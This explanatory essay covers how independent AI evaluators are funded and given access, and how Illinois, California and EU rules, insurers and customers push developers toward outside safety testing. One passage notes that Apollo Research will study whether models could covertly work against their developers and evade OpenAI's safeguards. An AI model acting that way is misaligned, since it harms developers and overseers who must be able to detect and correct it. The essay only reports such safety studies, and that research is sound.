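Some evaluators refuse to take money from developers. Donors fund METR, while AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC reports. The two figures are not directly comparable because donors may spread those commitments over several years. OpenAI paid METR nothing for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

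The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, or AVERI, also took no payment for its audit of Google DeepMind. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six companies, including Google DeepMind, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Donors are therefore subsidising some of the richest companies in the industry. A developer gets an outside opinion on its models without paying for the evaluator's staff, and that opinion may reassure customers and regulators. The public also benefits if the evaluator publishes what it finds. Charities and wealthy individuals provide the money here, as taxpayers did in the example of five developers.

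Other arrangements are more commercial. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to place evaluators from Faculty, its specialist AI business, inside Anthropic. Neither the fee nor its size relative to Accenture's other work with Anthropic is public. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* explains what each will do but gives no fees:

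- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work looks most like an ordinary service for a customer. The other three could embarrass OpenAI if they find something serious, so it matters more who pays them and who can end the arrangement.

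### Payment, access and independence

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Suppose ten developers each pay it $1 million, and it expects to lose any customer that receives a harsh report. Publishing one such report would cost it a tenth of its income, and more if other developers also left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told CNBC that evaluators in this position might "start rubber-stamping stuff". Accenture has a further reason to be lenient, because another part of the firm promotes the use of Anthropic's products. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies' press releases did not address this possible conflict.

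Evaluators that refuse payment still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. METR has disclosed that its access and free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate the Astra model in five business days and reduced the scope of its tests, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio uses for its disclosures, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

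OpenAI's new agreements may not change this much. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised outside researchers the same access as employees, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

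Personal ties are another concern. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had finished.

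Joe Bak-Coleman argues that AI evaluators' rules on conflicts of interest are too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links through donors and staff between the AI industry and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. These gaps matter for METR and AVERI as well, since an evaluator that takes no fee still has to please its donors. They show that evaluators could be biased, but not that any of them softened a report.

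Stricter rules would also shrink a field that Freedman puts at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. A ban on all past connections might leave independent evaluators who lack the expertise to do the work.

A more promising change is to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and arrange their funding. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested pooled industry money, or a rule that the companies under audit "can pay but not select". Anthropic also says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, though it is paying Accenture directly for now.

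If a pool assigned the ten contracts in the example above, an evaluator could publish a harsh report without losing the developer's fee. If contributions were mandatory, developers that avoid outside testing would also help pay for it. Pooling would do less to improve access, because a developer could still limit an evaluator to four days and a restricted account.

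## Whether laws, customers and insurers make developers adopt safety tools

A law can get an evaluator access to an unreleased model, which pooled funding can't. A law that requires every developer to have a safety tool can also raise the value of a free one. In the example of five developers, a later user that downloads the tool gains 3 units compared with going without it. If the law required the tool and no free version were available, that developer would have to build its own for 12 units and would save only 4, a loss of 8. With the free tool it still gains 3, so under the law the release is worth 11 units to it.

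Later users get all of that extra value if the builder gives the tool away. A builder that can withhold the tool can charge each of them up to 11 instead of 3, so four customers might pay as much as 44 in total for something that cost 12. A second builder selling a similar tool would bring the price down.

A duty to build or buy a tool imposes a fixed cost, which is hardest on small developers. A cost of 12 units is 1.2 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns 1,000 units, but 24 per cent for one that earns 50. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small developers, as Illinois and California mostly have.

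### Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

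Illinois modeled its law on California's SB 53, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The two laws use the same thresholds for computing and revenue, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and Wilson Sonsini notes that SB 53 also requires a safety framework. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California or New York. Advocates pushed for one in both states without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

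The Illinois Act doesn't name any tool or set a maximum level of risk. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has a framework that covers the required subjects and has followed it. Since the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious company may promise less. But the framework has to explain how the developer incorporates international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, so once most developers use a free test, a company that leaves it out will have to explain why.

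The fines are small for companies of this size, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its November rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 20 minutes. Publishing the audits may matter more, because customers and insurers will be able to read them.

The Act reaches some developers with weak safeguards but not all. Crowell & Moring think the three state laws in effect cover every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply wherever users in those states can access a model. A small AI unit of a large company can't avoid the audit by having low revenue, because its affiliates' revenue also counts. But a developer that gives away a powerful open-weight model and earns little would avoid the audit. It would only have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.

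### Europe's moving standard

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Providers that don't sign it must show compliance another way, which means more paperwork and less legal certainty, according to AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

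The Code creates a stronger demand for safety tools than the Illinois Act does. Its official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories to use evaluation methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. A builder that publishes a better test may therefore raise the standard for its rivals, who save the cost of inventing the test but can no longer skip it. The Code also encourages signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and says that cheaper methods with equally good results should be considered for wider use.

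The Code exempts a model from its commitment to protect models against theft if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download something better. Each stronger open-weight release can therefore spare other developers the cost of this protection.

Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their reports and can ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside testing. They can also base the required framework on a template that METR (2025) placed in the public domain. A version also exists in French and Chinese, though METR warns that nobody has reviewed it for legal compliance.

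The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties, but they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the EU doesn't raise the threshold, many more later users will need tests and evaluators.

### Relying on a similarly safe model

Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor differences that don't matter for the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The exemption applies to one kind of risk at a time,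 so a model might qualify for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

Developers that release several models at once gain most. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and demonstrating the safety of Opus first. If outside testing costs 3 units per model and the two smaller models qualify to skip it, the developer pays 3 instead of 9. A rival with only one model still pays 3 and saves nothing.

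Later users will find it harder to rely on someone else's model, because a developer needs to know the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards well. The Code assumes this knowledge for the developer's own models and for any model where the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A start-up therefore can't use Claude as a reference to show that its own model is no more dangerous. It might be able to use an open-weight model with thorough documentation, but only if that model was on the market before the Code came out or has itself been through the full assessment. Old reference models also quickly stop being useful, because a new model that scores higher than the reference no longer qualifies.

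### What auditors need and what it costs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and assess the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors would monitor the company continuously and could rule out any significant deception.

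The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Depending on the level, auditors may need access to staff, a model's internals, its training process, and records of how the company uses its computing power. Costs rise with each level, and according to the paper, automation will probably remove only some of them.

The Illinois Act gives auditors a right to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can restrict note-taking and make them read the material on its premises. The Code is more specific about testing, and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio got for Astra. If a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, as long as it allows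 for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of evaluators would therefore weaken the duty to use them.

In 2026, AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded, worked with Google DeepMind to test a way of giving evaluators access to a model. Evaluators usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could read them, because developers almost never hand over their weights. In the pilot, both sides approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and weights were brought together inside a sealed part of a Google computer. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

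MINT Research reports that this added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost, and that the main expense was legal agreements and code review. On a $40,000 set of tests, 5 per cent is $2,000, or four hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour. The technology was mostly a shared tool, OpenMined's PySyft. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the software took nearly a decade and more than 400 contributors to build, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used it for a second evaluation of the same model. If later audits can reuse the contracts and approved code as well, they should cost much less than the first.

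The pilot was a modest test, however. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that fits on one chip, and nobody published a safety score. The evaluators could not see some of Google's code, and they relied on Google's own services to verify the sealed computer.

### How a weak rule can backfire

The Illinois Act and the Code's safety chapter both regulate the companies that develop models. The model by Laufer and colleagues suggests that it would be riskier to regulate only the deployers. In their model, events happen in this order:

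1. The regulator announces a minimum safety standard.
2. The provider and the deployer agree how to split the revenue.
3. The provider invests in safety.
4. The deployer adds its own work and sells the product.

Because the provider invests first, it can predict how the deployer will respond. Without a standard, any safety work the provider skips is missing from the finished product, and the provider loses its share of the revenue that work would have brought in. If the deployer has to meet a standard, it must make up for the skipped work, so the provider no longer loses that revenue.

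In the earlier example with an equal revenue split, the unregulated product had a safety level of 1. A standard for the deployer below 0.75 changes nothing, because the provider earns more by continuing to invest. Between 0.75 and 1, the provider stops investing and safety falls to the legal minimum. Above 1, the standard makes the product safer, but the provider contributes only enough to keep the deployer from quitting. At 1.2, the provider raises safety by about 0.1 and its profit rises from 0.75 to 1.19, while the deployer adds the remaining safety and earns nothing. A deployer that expected this would ask for more than half of the revenue.

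Laufer and colleagues also give an example with one provider and three deployers. A standard that applied only to the deployers made two of the three products less safe, but one that applied only to the provider made all three slightly safer.

Tsoy's model doesn't produce this effect because its deployers make up for whatever the provider leaves out, even without a standard. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, an unregulated deployer adds the same amount of safety regardless of what the provider does. Real deployers can't fully retrain a model they rent, so they probably can't make up for everything the provider leaves out. A rule that applied only to hospitals or travel agencies could therefore reduce safety if model developers used it as an excuse to do less.

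### Large builders or later users

Critics of safety rules often argue that such rules protect large companies from small competitors. Support for the Illinois law appears to fit that view. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it, according to Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and an industry trade group opposed it, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*.

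The revenue threshold exempts the smallest competitors from the audit. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is at most 1 per cent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and about 0.006 per cent for Anthropic at its current rate. The burden is uneven but unlikely to drive anyone out of the market. Developers also have to pay the state's costs of running the law, and the Act doesn't specify whether they pay equal shares or according to size.

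The rules are more likely to favour large developers that already test carefully over large ones that don't. OpenAI and Anthropic had outsiders test their models before any law required it, so they have less to change. xAI, which disclosed no outside testing before release, would have more to do. This gives the leaders an advantage, but a safety law is supposed to require more change from developers that test less.

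Free tools reduce this advantage because a company that starts late can download Inspect, Petri and METR's template, but they can't supply an auditor's time. MultiState estimates that the field has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, and Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that AVERI is not trying to become a large auditing firm. If qualified auditors are still scarce when the duty starts, they can raise their fees, and some of the money that companies save by using free tools will go to them.

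### A mutual insurer for shared research

Insurers could also make developers adopt safety tools, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident. Full cover then costs about $100 million a year, before the insurer's expenses. If a safeguard halves the risk, the insurer can cut the premium by $50 million if the developer promises to use it.

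Insurance creates moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to be careful when someone else pays for its accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. These can include inspections, deductibles and safety research. Insurers in other industries have done all of this, but some have also charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged clients to hide information.

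Trout's solution is a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. A mutual could pay for research that no member would fund alone. If the five developers in the example jointly spend 12 on the tool, each pays 2.4, plus 1 for adoption, and saves 4, for a gain of 0.6. But if one developer leaves and the mutual still publishes the tool, the other four each pay 3, plus 1 for adoption, and gain nothing, while the one that left pays only for adoption and gains 3.

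For this reason, and because Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to form by itself, the proposal relies on a law requiring a few major developers to buy cover, mainly for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. The law would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they would neither share the cost of research nor give the company an outside inspector.

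The argument for shared research is convincing, but the cover would be hard to price. An insurer can estimate the cost of car accidents from millions of past claims, whereas no AI developer has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. If the mutual can't tell how much a safeguard lowers the risk, it can't offer the right discount for using it. It might still choose good research projects, since that requires less precision.

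### What customers ask for

Customers have the most reason to demand protection from accidents that would hurt them. Trout expects insurance to add little there, because the market already gives companies some reason to prevent such accidents. Sales by Amazon, Microsoft and Promptfoo's rivals show that deployers buy filters and testing tools for their own products. Deployers have less reason to refuse to rent a model until an outsider has tested whether it could help someone make biological weapons, because that test would mostly protect other people.

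Supporters of audits hope that large customers will go further. The Decoder reports that, without a government mandate, business customers and insurers could push developers towards outside audits. Brundage and colleagues add that doubts about whether AI is trustworthy can stop companies from using it even where it would help them, so a good audit might bring in sales. These predictions are plausible, but they aren't evidence of what buyers do. Better evidence would be contracts that require an outside test, or a developer that lost customers after a bad report. The audits that Illinois requires from 2028 should make such losses easier to find, because customers will be able to compare developers' reports before they sign.
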